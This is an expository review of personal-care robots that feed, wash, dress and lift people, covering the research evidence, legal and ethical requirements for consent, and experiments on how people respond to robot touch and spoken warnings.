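# Consent, error tolerance and trust in robots that perform personal care on the body

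## Robots that feed, dress, wash and groom people

Personal-care robots physically help people with tasks that most adults do for themselves, such as eating, drinking, dressing, washing, shaving and getting out of bed. Health professionals call these tasks activities of daily living. Robots that give this kind of help are called physically assistive robots, while socially assistive robots talk to people, remind them of things or keep them company. Many care recipients, the people whose bodies the robots touch, cannot push a machine away, and some cannot easily tell it to stop.

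Research in this field concentrates heavily on feeding, so the evidence there is a good deal firmer than it is for dressing or grooming. In *Physically Assistive Robots*, Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak (2023) screened 1,981 papers and kept the 87 that reported a user study of a mobile robot or robot arm for disabled or older people. They list 19 papers on eating, six on dressing and three on bathing or grooming, although dressing and bathing are among the tasks people most often need help with. They found none on toileting or getting out of bed, which may call for more specialised hardware. The dressing papers all tested single functions, such as tracking the wearer's posture, rather than a whole system. One of the grooming papers, from 2012, modelled the forces that able-bodied people apply when they wipe and shave their faces. Half of the 87 papers involved no participant with a disability,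 and Nanavati and colleagues warn against generalising from people who can move freely to people who cannot.

### The machines

Table-mounted feeders are the oldest of these robots and the easiest to buy. In the 1970s a user of the Morewood Spoon Lifter pushed food into a pedal-controlled spoon with a rod worn on the head. A company later sold the device as the Winsford Feeder, and one man whom Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *FEAST*, interviewed had relied on Winsfords for more than 20 years, until his second one broke. Most of the later products have gone. Jenamani and colleagues found only two still on sale, Obi and Neater Eater, and blamed the fixed, pre-programmed movements of such machines for their limited uptake. (The makers of Obi count a third, the Mealtime Partner.)

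Obi is a small robotic arm beside a dish with four compartments. The user picks a compartment and calls for each bite with any kind of switch they can operate. The United States regulates Obi in its lowest-risk class of medical device, and some public and private insurers have paid for it. Fairman's *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device* (August 2026) reports on a one-week home trial of the latest model with 15 users, 14 caregivers and 13 clinicians. Users' average impairment in feeding themselves fell from 3.80 to 0.60, and there were no injuries or malfunctions. The manufacturer ran the trial and measured the improvement on its own unvalidated scale, so the result is better evidence that Obi works in people's homes than of how much it helps. The spoon could also be improved. *Kiri-Spoon* (2025) describes sessions at a Virginia care home in which therapists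 and four residents compared Obi's standard spoon with a new utensil fitted to the same arm.

Wheelchair-mounted arms are larger, carry cameras and force sensors, and plan a new movement for each bite. No feeding system built on them is sold commercially yet. FEAST, from Cornell University, uses one arm that swaps tools to feed, hold a cup with a straw and wipe the mouth. It can be mounted on the user's wheelchair or on a movable stand. In January 2025 two people with severe motor impairments, both co-authors of the research, each ate three meals with it at home. Thirteen care recipients tried another Cornell feeding arm in a laboratory, a New York medical centre and a Connecticut home, according to Advanced Science News' *using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*. Longer trials are beginning, and the Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) mentions a Cornell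 feeding robot that spent a month in someone's home.

Mobile manipulators have one or two arms on a wheeled base, so the same machine can fetch a cup and then hold it to someone's lips. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes 428 feeds of the paper's first author by one such robot over 22 days of trials, followed by its use in the home of Henry Evans, who lost his speech and the use of his limbs after a stroke. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that repeated home use of this kind of robot is still uncommon.

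Lifting a whole person is harder still. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, November 2026) showed AIREC, a humanoid on wheels, lifting a medical mannequin from a hospital bed into a wheelchair with no human help. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and the robot's joints can carry about 35 kg at most, which rules out nearly every adult. The robot also replayed a movement worked out in simulation, without using sensor readings to correct it along the way. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), describes a Shenzhen company's humanoid care robots as able to help with toileting, bathing, feeding and dressing. It mentions pilots of similar products in care homes but gives no trial results.

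The table shows how far some of these machines have progressed. Most of the prices are approximate and come from *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues). The higher price for Obi comes from the retailer eSpecial Needs' page *Obi 3 Robotic Feeding Device*.

| Machine | Mount | Approximate price | Furthest stage by late 2026 |
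|---|---|---|---|
| Neater Eater | Table | $6,500 | On sale |
| Obi | Table | $8,625; third generation $12,950 | On sale |
| Research feeding arms | Wheelchair | $50,000 | Home trials, from single meals to about a month |
| Stretch, steered by its user | Wheeled base | $17,950 | Weeks in a home, feeding included |
| Two-armed mobile manipulator | Wheeled base | $400,000 | Feeding trial in one user's home |
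| AIREC | Wheeled base | None published | Laboratory, with a mannequin |

Salon machines, which glue on eyelash extensions or work on hair, differ from all of these because their clients are mostly able-bodied and come for cosmetic reasons.

### The people they touch

Feeding research has mostly served people with motor impairments but no cognitive impairment. The 21 care recipients who advised on FEAST had spinal cord injuries, cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis, muscular dystrophy and other conditions, and their physical abilities varied widely. One of the two people who used the robot at home could lean forward to take food from a fork. The other, with an injury high in the spinal cord, could barely move his neck and needed the robot to place food inside his mouth.

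Older people are a large intended market for these robots, but many are hesitant about using them. Among 104 Koreans aged 65 or over in a survey reported by The Korea Daily, 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies, 41.3% expected the robots to be hard to use, and 29.8% feared that fewer people would visit them.

Robots that touch the body have been used much less with people who have dementia. The trial of Obi excluded anyone who could not give informed consent or whose cognitive impairment prevented meaningful participation. This is a normal precaution, but it means the trial's results don't cover them. The robots that have been used with people with dementia mostly don't touch them. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a Stretch robot in the New Hampshire flat of a 59-year-old man with dementia. It rolls up to him, asks whether he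 wants to exercise and reminds him to eat and drink.

People may want a feeding robot because being fed by another person means eating at that person's pace, often with a sense of keeping them from something else. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues designed their feeding system with two men with quadriplegia. For a long time, one of them let only his mother feed him and otherwise went without eating. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me, and that would be huge". The other said he could take a bite, work for half an hour and take another without guilt, because nobody would be waiting. The two people who used FEAST at home also reported more control over the meal than they had with a caregiver.

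The preference has limits. The man who imagined eating without guilt also thought caregivers could reasonably prefer to feed him themselves if the robot took too long to set up. Another participant, who already had a way of feeding himself, gave the same robot the lowest usability grade in the study. These people value control over their own meal, and a robot is worth having to the extent that it gives them that control. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability among the persistent barriers to robot feeding.

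### One bite of food

A single mouthful passes through selection, acquisition and transfer, and the system that Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built shows what happens in each.

The user first selects a piece of food. The arm holds its camera above the plate and sends the picture to a web page on the user's phone or tablet. The user taps the food, a vision model proposes three outlines of what the user might have meant, and the user picks one. At this stage the robot has not touched anything, and the worst likely error is a mistaken tap.

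In bite acquisition, the robot picks up a piece of food. Software chooses one of seven fork movements based on how the piece looks, and the fork then approaches the food, enters it and lifts out. If the measured force passes a set limit during one of these steps, the robot stops that step and moves on to the next. Bite acquisition often fails because food is slippery and varied. A fork that lands a few millimetres off-centre can send a piece rolling across the plate. These failures happen at the plate, away from the user's mouth, and the user can send the arm back to try again.

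Bite transfer is the delicate part of robot feeding. When the user is ready, the arm moves to where the camera can see the face, locates the mouth and moves towards it in a straight line. In outside-mouth transfer, the arm stops at a distance the user has chosen, and the user leans in. In inside-mouth transfer, the utensil goes past the lips, and the robot controls where it touches and how hard. The person may have started to cough or turned to answer a question, or the camera may have misjudged where the face is. One user stopped trusting the face detection in some lighting and steered the arm manually because he did not want the fork near his eyes.

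The arm then withdraws. By default, the system waits for the user's go-ahead between stages, though the user can let some of them run automatically. Each pause gives the user a chance to refuse, but it also requires another press to continue.

### Consent, autonomy and error

Prior consent is agreement to a described kind of contact, given before the robot starts. A person who agrees to have a robot wash her forearms with a damp cloth has not agreed to have it wash her chest. Ongoing consent continues during the contact and can end at any moment. If she pulls her arm back halfway through the wash, she has withdrawn her ongoing consent, whatever she agreed to beforehand.

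A robot's level of autonomy is how much of a task it decides by itself rather than leaving to the user. Engineers commonly divide a task into sensing, planning and acting, and ask whether the robot or the user does each. In one drinking system covered in the survey by Nanavati and colleagues, the robot brings the glass and the user controls how far it tilts. If the robot also controlled the tilt, it would have to judge when the drinker had had enough, and a wrong judgement could send water down the drinker's windpipe.

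A retry or correction can fix a recoverable error, such as dropping a piece of broccoli from the fork. An irreversible error leaves a result that nobody can undo, or that only time can, such as a scratched eye or a fringe cut far too short, which another cut would only make shorter. Errors are classified by their consequences, so the same fault in the machine can cause either kind. If a robot misjudges the position of the mouth by three centimetres, it might put yoghurt on the chin or a fork in the eye, depending on the direction of the error.

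### Intended contact and accidental collision

Industrial robot safety developed around machines that, unlike care robots, have no need to touch people. Factories put welding arms behind fences and cut the power when somebody opened the gate. Collaborative robots later worked beside people without fences, and safety standards limited how hard they could bump someone by accident. In both cases, contact with a person is a fault that engineers try to make rare and mild. A robot that detects contact can usually just stop, because the worker will step back.

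A shaving robot has to touch the user, so it cannot stop at every contact. Feeding software must also allow contact while avoiding collisions. Nanavati and colleagues' system treats the user and wheelchair as an obstacle when it plans the arm's larger movements, then moves the fork straight toward the user's face. Its force limits are far below the maximum that standards permit for collaborative robots, because a knock that a healthy worker could easily tolerate would be far too forceful for a fork against the gums.

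The robot needs a reference for normal contact so that it can react to departures from it. The survey describes feeding and shaving robots that stop at an unusual force, a wince or an unexpected sound. Detecting these depends on knowing what is usual, which is why the 2012 study of people shaving themselves was useful. Stopping is not always safe. A fork that stops in mid-air does no harm, but one that stops between the teeth of someone who is coughing might, and a robot that stops while carrying a person leaves them suspended in its arms.

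How a robot touches a person matters as well as how much force it uses. Miller and colleagues trained simulated robots to move a human body to a wheelchair. For comparison, they trained some with a conventional reward for bringing the body closer to its goal. Some of those robots threw the body, and one carried it upside down by the ankles. Their own method rewarded movement towards the wheelchair only while the robot kept the body close at chosen points, and robots trained this way did not throw the body.

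The researchers then added random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest to represent spasms and other unexpected movements. The robot learned to hold the body more tightly against itself. This is a good response to a spasm, but a person struggling to get free would also produce sudden forces, and the training did not teach the robot to tell the two apart.

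## Obtaining consent before the first contact

In common-law countries, harmful contact that could otherwise count as battery is usually lawful if the person consents to it. A robot has no legal standing, so the duty to get consent falls on the people who build, install and activate it. They need the care recipient's agreement before the robot first touches her, and a signed form may not be enough.

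### What valid consent needs

In *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction*, Lintvedt (2022) quotes the legal scholar Roger Brownsword on what a full account of consent has to address, including the person's capacity to consent, whether the consent is free and informed, how far it extends, and how people signal it.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision at hand. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, explain that the law typically judges capacity by age and mental competence, and that agreement from someone who lacks capacity is no defence. Paralysis and loss of speech are not evidence of incapacity. For example, a man who spells out words with his eyes can still decide whether he wants a robot to bring a fork near his face.

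Information given before consent should focus more on the contact than on the machinery. The care recipient needs to know where the robot will touch her, what it will touch her with, what tends to go wrong and how she can stop it. Vague wording can hide what she is agreeing to. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. "Help with eating" is just as vague, because it could mean that the robot holds a fork in front of her lips or that it puts the fork into her mouth.

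A person offered a feeding robot is free to refuse it only if they have another acceptable way to eat. They don't need to give a technical reason. According to *A Community-Centered Design Framework*, care recipients often reject help with feeding because meals are tied to their identity, culture and family life. An engineer who treats every refusal as a misunderstanding will keep explaining the robot to people who already understand it and don't want it.

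The scope of consent is the range of contact a person agrees to, such as contact with the forearms but not the chest. *PrioriTouch* (2025) had people rate their comfort with robot contact on 37 regions of the body in situations that included bathing and dressing, with separate ratings for practical help, emergencies and sympathetic touch. Designers can use such ratings to choose sensible defaults, but a robot still needs each person's permission to touch a region, even one with a high average rating.

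The robot's behaviour may also change after the person has consented to it. Users of FEAST, the Cornell mealtime robot, can alter its behaviour by describing what they want in ordinary language, and the software checks that each change is safe. The care recipients whom Jenamani and colleagues interviewed wanted to understand and predict the robot's behaviour after such changes. A safety check can't establish that the care recipient agrees to the new behaviour, so if a relative changes the settings, somebody should ask the care recipient again before the next meal.

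Finally, the person needs a way to say yes and no that works for her body and that the people around her recognise, and she needs a backup. Nanavati and colleagues list things that can go wrong during a robot-fed meal, including a failed network, a failed tablet and voice control that stops working in a noisy room. Any of these could take away a user's only means of refusing.

### Joining a study, allowing recordings and accepting touch

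A single consent form can cover three agreements: to take part in a study, to let researchers collect data, and to let a robot touch the body. Many robot studies need only the first two. In *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), participants signed a form that authorised recording and the use of their data for academic research, and a robot then guided them to a pill bottle. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (2024) describes a more gradual process at a day-care hospital. A researcher telephoned eligible patients, posted them a letter about the study and explained it again when they arrived, before giving them a form to sign. This gave patients time to think and several chances to say no. But they were agreeing to a filmed conversation with a robot, so a feeding study that copied the procedure would still have to add questions about touch.

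A person may give one of the three agreements and refuse another. She might be happy for a robot to feed her but not want engineers to keep a video of her chewing. Someone else might gladly spend an hour discussing robots that feed people but never want one near his mouth. The agreements also end differently. A person can stop the contact at once and stay in the study, but researchers may still hold the recordings after someone leaves the study.

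Cameras complicate consent because a robot may need one to work. Rosén, Billing and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* that researchers can unintentionally collect sensitive data when the same sensors run the robot and record the participant. A feeding arm that finds the mouth by camera has to process pictures of the face, but it doesn't have to store them, so a consent form should ask about storage separately. Other people at the table may appear in the pictures too. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* includes bystanders, and the institutions that deploy robots, among those involved in consent.

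### Explicit and implicit consent

Sarathy and colleagues take their account of consent from tort law, the law of wrongs for which one person can sue another. They define actual consent as a state of mind, a person's willingness to let something happen. A robot can detect only the words or gestures that show this willingness. Actual consent is express when the person states it in speech or writing and inferred when others judge it from the person's conduct. Weaker kinds of consent cover cases where willingness is missing, unknown or half-hearted. The table lists these categories, with examples from feeding where plausible ones exist.

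| Kind of consent | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | The person says or writes that she agrees | "Yes, bring the fork to my lips" |
| Inferred | Her conduct shows that she is willing | She leans towards the fork and opens her mouth |
| Apparent | She is not willing, but others reasonably believe that she is | She opens her mouth to speak and a helper gives her food |
| Presumed | Nobody has asked, but she would reasonably be expected to agree | A helper pushes her arm away from a spilling hot drink |
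| Constructive | The law allows a minor act despite her objection | A police officer makes a driver wait at an accident scene |
| Reluctant | She goes along with it without wanting to | She accepts the robot because the caregiver looks busy |

Human caregivers routinely rely on implicit consent, and a robot that asked permission for each movement of each joint would be unbearable. Sarathy and colleagues make the same point about robots in elder care. But implicit consent depends on shared custom. A nurse can take a patient's arm to measure her blood pressure because nearly everyone knows what happens in a clinic. People have no such customs yet for a robot arm approaching the face, so a designer has little basis for presuming that they agree. Apparent consent is also unreliable, because it depends on what somebody could reasonably believe. When software misreads an open mouth, a court would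 probably have to ask what the manufacturer or the care provider believed. One of FEAST's two home users anticipated this problem and chose a long, continuous opening of the mouth as his signal, because an ordinary one would have set the robot off whenever he talked.

Consent to the first contact should be express. Once a care recipient has agreed in words to a described kind of contact, her later movements have an agreed meaning, and a robot can reasonably act on some of them.

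Sarathy and colleagues reasoned from legal cases and imagined examples involving waiters and robot vacuum cleaners. They ran no experiment on how people consent to a robot. Their category of reluctant consent may be the most useful for personal care, although it has the least legal force. A caregiver who hears a resigned "fine" should ask what is wrong, even though a court might accept that answer as a defence.

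### Privacy of the body

Roboticists who write about privacy usually mean control over information, a focus Lintvedt criticises in *Thermal Imaging in Robotics as a Privacy Enhancing or Privacy Invasive Measure*. Some researchers have proposed putting a robot with a thermal camera outside a bathroom to detect falls, reasoning that an image without a recognisable face protects privacy. Lintvedt replies that thermal images can reveal a person's health and emotions, and that privacy also concerns the body, personal space and the freedom to make one's own decisions.

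Treating privacy only as data protection leaves out physical privacy, which covers who or what may touch a person, enter the bathroom while she is undressed and decide when the washing starts. A bathing robot could encrypt every image, delete them all each night and meet the strictest data-protection standards while still washing someone who had never agreed to it.

Lintvedt's chapter *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because users can't readily understand what such a robot can do or is meant to do. In many cases people could give only a bare yes or no, and consent would then be the wrong concept to rely on.

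This objection seems too strong for a robot that does one job. Patients validly consent to anaesthesia without understanding the chemistry, provided they know what will happen to them and what the serious risks are. A care recipient can understand a feeding arm in the same way, especially after watching it miss a few times. The objection is more convincing when even the manufacturer can't predict what the robot will do. More explanation won't help then, so the supplier should narrow what the robot is allowed to do before asking anyone to consent, and consent still doesn't excuse a badly built machine.

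### Lifelike robots and false expectations

People often have mistaken ideas about robots, and researchers can make this worse. Rosén and colleagues object even to the term "care robot", since it may lead people to expect a machine capable of caring. They also discuss experiments in which a hidden person operates the robot. Participants can leave with a false idea of what the robot can do by itself, and may lose trust when a later robot disappoints them. This deception matters more when the robot touches the body, because someone who agreed to let software guide a fork has not agreed to let a hidden person do it.

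In *Reimagining Informed Consent in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosén and Geiskkovitch (2025) argue that current consent practice overlooks the social, psychological and physical side of meeting a robot, and that mismatched expectations can lead to deception, excessive trust and psychological harm. They introduced a framework called RoboConsent, which is meant to make consent more transparent and user-centred. Kataoka (2025), in *Rethinking trust and consent in human-robot interactions*, reports that Rosén had begun applying it empirically to explore how consent can be designed and evaluated. RoboConsent grew out of work on social robots, so anyone using it for a feeding arm would need to add the physical risks.

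Berzuk and colleagues doubt that information can solve the problem. They argue that faces, voices and lifelike movements set off social responses that people have from infancy, and that these responses persist even in people who know they are dealing with a machine. Someone could therefore understand a consent form fully and still give way to the robot. They cite an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue with a dull task whenever they tried to quit. Almost half obeyed the robot, although they had been told they could stop at any time. A feeding robot that warmly suggested one more spoonful might get similar compliance.

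Lifelike design doesn't necessarily undermine consent. Berzuk and colleagues accept that people don't simply mistake robots for living things, and the effect of lifelike design may be weaker in person than on a screen. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that people who watched videos of a robot rated it higher on having a mind when it behaved socially (an average of 2.39) than when it didn't (1.79), but social behaviour and framing made no such difference in a real-world setting. Lifelike movement can also inform people. A robot that hesitates before it takes a plate gives the diner time to object, and a fork that slows down near the lips could do the same. Human caregivers also smile and coax, and few people would say this makes consent to their care impossible.

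Berzuk and colleagues have an answer to the last point, because a patient can affect a human caregiver's feelings in return but not a robot's. A caregiver who sees a patient's distress may feel bad and stop. The study of videos and real robots doesn't refute their argument either, because it measured whether people thought the robot had a mind, not whether they did what it told them. On balance, the argument doesn't rule out consent to lifelike robots, but it is a good reason to keep the robot out of the consent conversation. A person should ask the questions, and the robot shouldn't plead, praise or look disappointed.

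Researchers are also developing plainer ways to inform people. University of Manitoba's *Communicating Robot Capabilities with Labels* describes a prototype system of warning labels for robots' hazardous capabilities. RO-MAN's *Technical Program for Wednesday August 27, 2025* (2025) lists a virtual-reality experiment with 106 people in which a robot's explanation of how it handled personal data was clearer through one channel than through several at once. Although the experiment was about data, it may be worth explaining a feeding arm before demonstrating it rather than during the demonstration.

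### How studies obtain consent

Feeding studies begin with ethics board approval and a signed consent form. In a laboratory test of *Kiri-Spoon*, 16 adults without mobility limitations (average age 22.5) gave written consent under their university's rules before feeding themselves with a robot arm. A form may be nearly enough for participants like these, since they can lean back or get up if they dislike what happens. A care recipient who can't do either needs more preparation.

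Jenamani and colleagues held 90-minute video calls with care recipients and invited their caregivers to join. They showed videos of the robot feeding one person successfully, failing with another who could barely move her neck, and then succeeding with her by a different method. The calls were meant to collect design ideas, but videos that include failures also inform people honestly. A caregiver can help when the care recipient's speech is hard to follow, but the caregiver's presence can also make it harder for the recipient to answer frankly, particularly if the caregiver is tired and hopes that the robot will work.

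In other studies, people who were not the intended users took the risk first. The mobile manipulator in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* fed nine able-bodied people before it fed eight people with disabilities, so the team could tell the second group how the first group's meals had gone. People who used feeding robots at home for several days had far longer to prepare. FEAST's two home users began working with its developers more than two years before their trial meals, and by then they had tried early versions and helped plan the studies. Their consent was probably about as well informed as consent to a robot can be, but they were also co-authors with a stake in the robot's success. Ordinary buyers would not have that stake or two years of preparation.

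Rosén and colleagues mention a trend of under-reporting ethical conduct in human-robot interaction research. If a paper states only that everyone signed a form, readers can't know what the participants understood, how many people declined, or whether anybody asked again on the second day. Dressing studies should also report what contact participants agreed to, because "help with a jacket" might involve touching the hand, the armpit or the back of the neck. Nebeker's *In the Digital Health Era, Can We Do Better* argues from five studies that consent should be a conversation. Researchers could publish the script of that conversation along with the robot's software.

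### Changing capacity, dementia and dependence

Capacity can change within a day. An infection, a new medicine or a bad night can leave someone unable to make a decision she could have made easily the previous afternoon. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity and requires others to give her practicable help before they conclude that she doesn't. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. She has to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice by any means, though retaining it briefly can be enough. A woman with dementia may therefore be able to consent to a robot-fed lunch that starts in five minutes even if she will have forgotten the conversation by evening, but she would need to have the conversation again the next day.

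Research on robots and dementia has mostly sought out people who can still consent. For *Co-STAR* (2026), dementia care managers helped recruit nine people with enough capacity to agree to a week with a robot that led mental exercises. Any spouse or partner also gave their own consent, but five of the nine participants lived alone. The researchers asked for daily use, and participants each completed between zero and eight sessions. People can ignore a talking robot with few consequences, but it is harder to ignore one that brings lunch.

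When dementia is advanced, other people have to decide. *Healing Spaces* (2020) tested a system of soothing sights and sounds with eight residents of a memory care facility, and the facility followed its own procedures for obtaining consent. This is practical, but the facility may also hope to save staff time. In England and Wales, family members have no automatic power to consent for an adult. An attorney whom the person appointed earlier may decide on personal care once that person lacks capacity. Otherwise, those providing the care must act in the person's best interests, taking account of the person's past and present wishes. The rules for research are stricter. Researchers must generally stop if a participant who lacks capacity appears to object, including by showing signs of resistance.

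Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on each other, supports giving weight to such signs. The political theorist Joan Tronto treats responsiveness, which includes attention to how the person receiving care experiences it, as an essential part of good care. On this view, a proxy's signature permits an attempt, but if the resident stiffens each time the robot's arm moves, her son's legal authority alone doesn't justify continuing. Harder cases, such as a resident who resists all washing and develops sores, need rules that her carers have settled in advance.

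People with full capacity can also be under pressure. Berzuk and colleagues discuss take-it-or-leave-it contracts, in which a customer who needs a service must accept whatever terms the company sets. They also favour treating vulnerability as something that circumstances and design can increase, rather than a fixed trait of certain groups. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar worry about factories, where workers may formally agree to work beside robots without understanding what that involves. A care recipient can be in a worse position than a worker, because if the agency that sends her caregivers also supplies the robot, she may suspect that refusing it will mean fewer visits from them. The agency should put in writing that refusing won't reduce her visits, and somebody outside the agency should ask for her consent.

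### A consent conversation before the first meal

Suppose Ruth, who is 61 and has multiple sclerosis, has been invited to join a university study and try eating a meal with a feeding arm like the one Nanavati and colleagues built. She has no trouble understanding, but her arms are weak and her speech becomes hard to follow by evening. Daniel, an occupational therapist who works for neither the university nor her care agency, visits her at 11 a.m. the day before the meal.

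Daniel first tells her that her usual caregiver will be there tomorrow and will feed her if she says no or changes her mind after two bites. He then explains that the arm will pick up a piece of food, find her face with a camera and bring the fork to just in front of her lips, and that she will lean forward to take the bite. The arm may drop food or fail to find her face. If she coughs or wants to talk, she should hold the arm back. It is set to stop approaching her face if it measures a force above one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. Daniel adds that this makes an injury less likely but doesn't rule one out, and that the worst accident would be a fork in the eye.

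When he asks her to explain the plan in her own words, Ruth says that the robot will put the food in her mouth. He corrects this and asks again. Then he sits in front of the arm himself and eats three pieces of melon, moving the plate before the last one so that she can see the fork miss. Ruth practises next, with an empty fork that stays well away from her face, and presses the stop button several times. They agree that if she can't reach the button, she will turn her head to the left and Daniel will stop the arm.

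Daniel asks Ruth for each agreement separately. She agrees to join the study. She accepts that the camera has to see her face, but she doesn't want anyone to keep the pictures. She agrees to let the robot feed her with a fork for one lunch, while Daniel is in the room. When he asks whether the robot may also wipe her mouth, she says, "I suppose so," and he records her answer as a no.

The next day Daniel asks Ruth again before he switches on the arm. She has slept badly and would rather not. Her caregiver feeds her lunch, as promised, and Daniel arranges to come back on Thursday.

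## Asking, signalling and stopping during contact

A person being fed by a robot may change their mind halfway through a bite, so the robot can't rely on earlier consent and needs a way to find out whether they still agree. It can ask before each touch, announce what it is about to do, show where it will touch, read the person's movements for signs that they are ready, or carry on until somebody stops it. Designers can combine these methods, but each places a different burden on the user and fails in a different way.

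| Method | What the user has to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each touch | Answer every time | She says yes out of habit, or can't answer with her mouth full |
| Announce the touch | Listen, and object in time | The voice startles her, noise drowns it out, or she can't object quickly enough |
| Show where the touch will land | Watch the robot | She can't see the display |
| Read cues | Very little, when it works | The software misreads her, so she watches it anxiously or holds herself still |
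| Proceed until stopped | Nothing, until something is wrong | She can't reach the stop, and the robot carries on |

The most important difference between asking, announcing and proceeding until stopped is what happens when the person doesn't respond. A robot that asks waits for an answer before touching her. With the other two methods, the robot touches her anyway, even if she is silent because she is choking or her tablet has failed. Asking is safer but takes more effort from the person. At three questions per bite, a lunch of 30 bites would need 90 answers.

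### A robot nurse that wiped people's arms

*An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people's responses to a robot's touch depend on what they believe the touch is for, and whether a spoken warning helps. Cody, a two-armed robot on wheels, wiped the forearms of 56 people aged 18 to 29, most of them engineering students, as each lay on a hospital bed in a mock ward. The experimenters said that the robot would mimic nursing duties by gesturing with its arms, and they read out a list of risks that included undesirable contact, but they didn't say that the robot would touch anyone.

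After two quiet minutes, the robot Cody reached over and took about seven seconds to lower a towel-covered paddle onto the person's forearm. It wiped 14 cm one way and 14 cm back with an average force of 2.4 newtons, then withdrew. An experimenter sat ready with a stop button.

The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 14 people in each of four groups. Cody told half the participants that it was cleaning them and the other half that everything would be all right and they were doing well. Within each half, half the people heard this before the touch and the other half afterwards. The arm moved the same way every time, so any difference between the groups should have come from what the robot said and when.

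People's reactions clearly depended on what they thought the touch was for. Ten of the 28 people who thought Cody was comforting them agreed that they would have preferred it not to touch their arm, compared with one of the 28 who thought it was cleaning them. People also rated the cleaning touch as more necessary (4.8 out of 7, against 2.9 for the comforting touch). All 56 then let the robot wipe their arm a second time, including the 11 who would have preferred no touch, so allowing a touch is weak evidence of wanting it.

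Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found a similar preference among 163 people who watched videos online. The robot in the videos either took a young man's temperature or comforted him about his migraines. Viewers who saw the robot touch him gave an average appropriateness rating of 7.3 out of 9 when it held his wrist to take his temperature and 4.5 when it patted his arm. They were judging a touch on somebody else's body, so the study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. But both results favour making the purpose of each touch plain during personal care and leaving out comforting pats unless the person has asked for them.

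The result for warnings was the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had expected. People who heard Cody speak before the touch reported feeling more keyed up (higher arousal). They also reported less positive feeling (25.1 against 30.0, on a scale from 10 to 50) and a stronger preference for not being touched. Nine of the 11 measures were worse with the warning, but only the difference in arousal remained statistically significant after correction for multiple measures, which weakens the finding.

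The result may also reflect this particular warning more than warnings in general. Skin sensors, which gave usable readings for 40 people, showed a similar jump in arousal whether the robot first spoke or moved its arm, so the slow reach seems to have worked as a warning in itself. Three of the people who had a spoken warning said that the voice startled them, and one of them called it "thundering". The comforting version of the warning didn't mention touch, so half of the people who had a spoken warning had no more idea than the others that the robot was about to wipe their arm. Still, when asked only how to make the interaction more comfortable, 11 of the 28 people who had no spoken warning wrote that they would have liked one.

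### Is a warning owed to people who like the touch better without one?

A robot should warn people before touching them, even if a better experiment, with a soft voice and a clear message, also found that they like its touch more when it comes unannounced. A warning gives people a chance to refuse, while ratings only measure how they felt about a touch that had already happened. Average comfort could rise even as someone who would have refused loses the chance to do so. Similarly, nurses should mention the needle before taking blood, even if patients might be calmer without being told.

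Comfort is part of good care, and a robot that announced every stroke of a washcloth could make a bath miserable. But a designer who removes the announcements because most people rate them badly makes that choice for the person being washed. Before the bath, someone can ask her whether she wants to hear about each touch, each new part of the body or only the start. If she chooses silence, she gives up the announcements but keeps her right to stop the robot.

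The participants in the experiment could also see the arm coming for several seconds and could have moved away. A care recipient who is blind, or who is lying on her side while a robot washes her back, gets no warning from a slow reach. She needs a spoken warning, or perhaps a light tap somewhere she has already agreed to be touched.

The experiment is more useful as a guide to how a robot should warn people. It should speak quietly, say where it will touch and why, and avoid breaking a long silence just before it moves. However, the six disabled diners interviewed for *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* mostly preferred beeps, lights or a simple screen to a talking robot, because speech could interrupt the conversation at the table. They wanted a signal before the arm moved, and one suggested red, yellow and green lights.

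### Letting the person make the contact

A robot can also ask for contact and let the person initiate it. Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* with 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88. A humanoid robot on wheels guided each person along a ten-metre path in a hospital. Depending on the condition, it asked them to hold its wrist, link arms with it or rest a forearm on its forearm, and it set off only once they had done so. In a fourth condition, they walked beside it without contact. Shortly before each stop, the robot announced that it was about to stop and asked the person to let go.

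This arrangement makes consent unusually easy to read because people give it by taking hold of the robot and withdraw it by letting go, so software doesn't have to interpret a nod. Participants gave forearm contact an average of 8.9 out of 10, walking without contact 8.6, holding the wrist 8.5 and linking arms 7.4. Linking arms also gave them the least room to move. They could vary their distance from the robot by only 13 cm, compared with 33 cm when they held its wrist. This may partly explain why they liked it least, although the study didn't test this.

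The participants were fit, and an experimenter walking behind them steered the robot. Frailer people may be less willing to touch a robot. Leven and colleagues describe an earlier trial in a nursing home in which only one of four residents chose to do so while walking.

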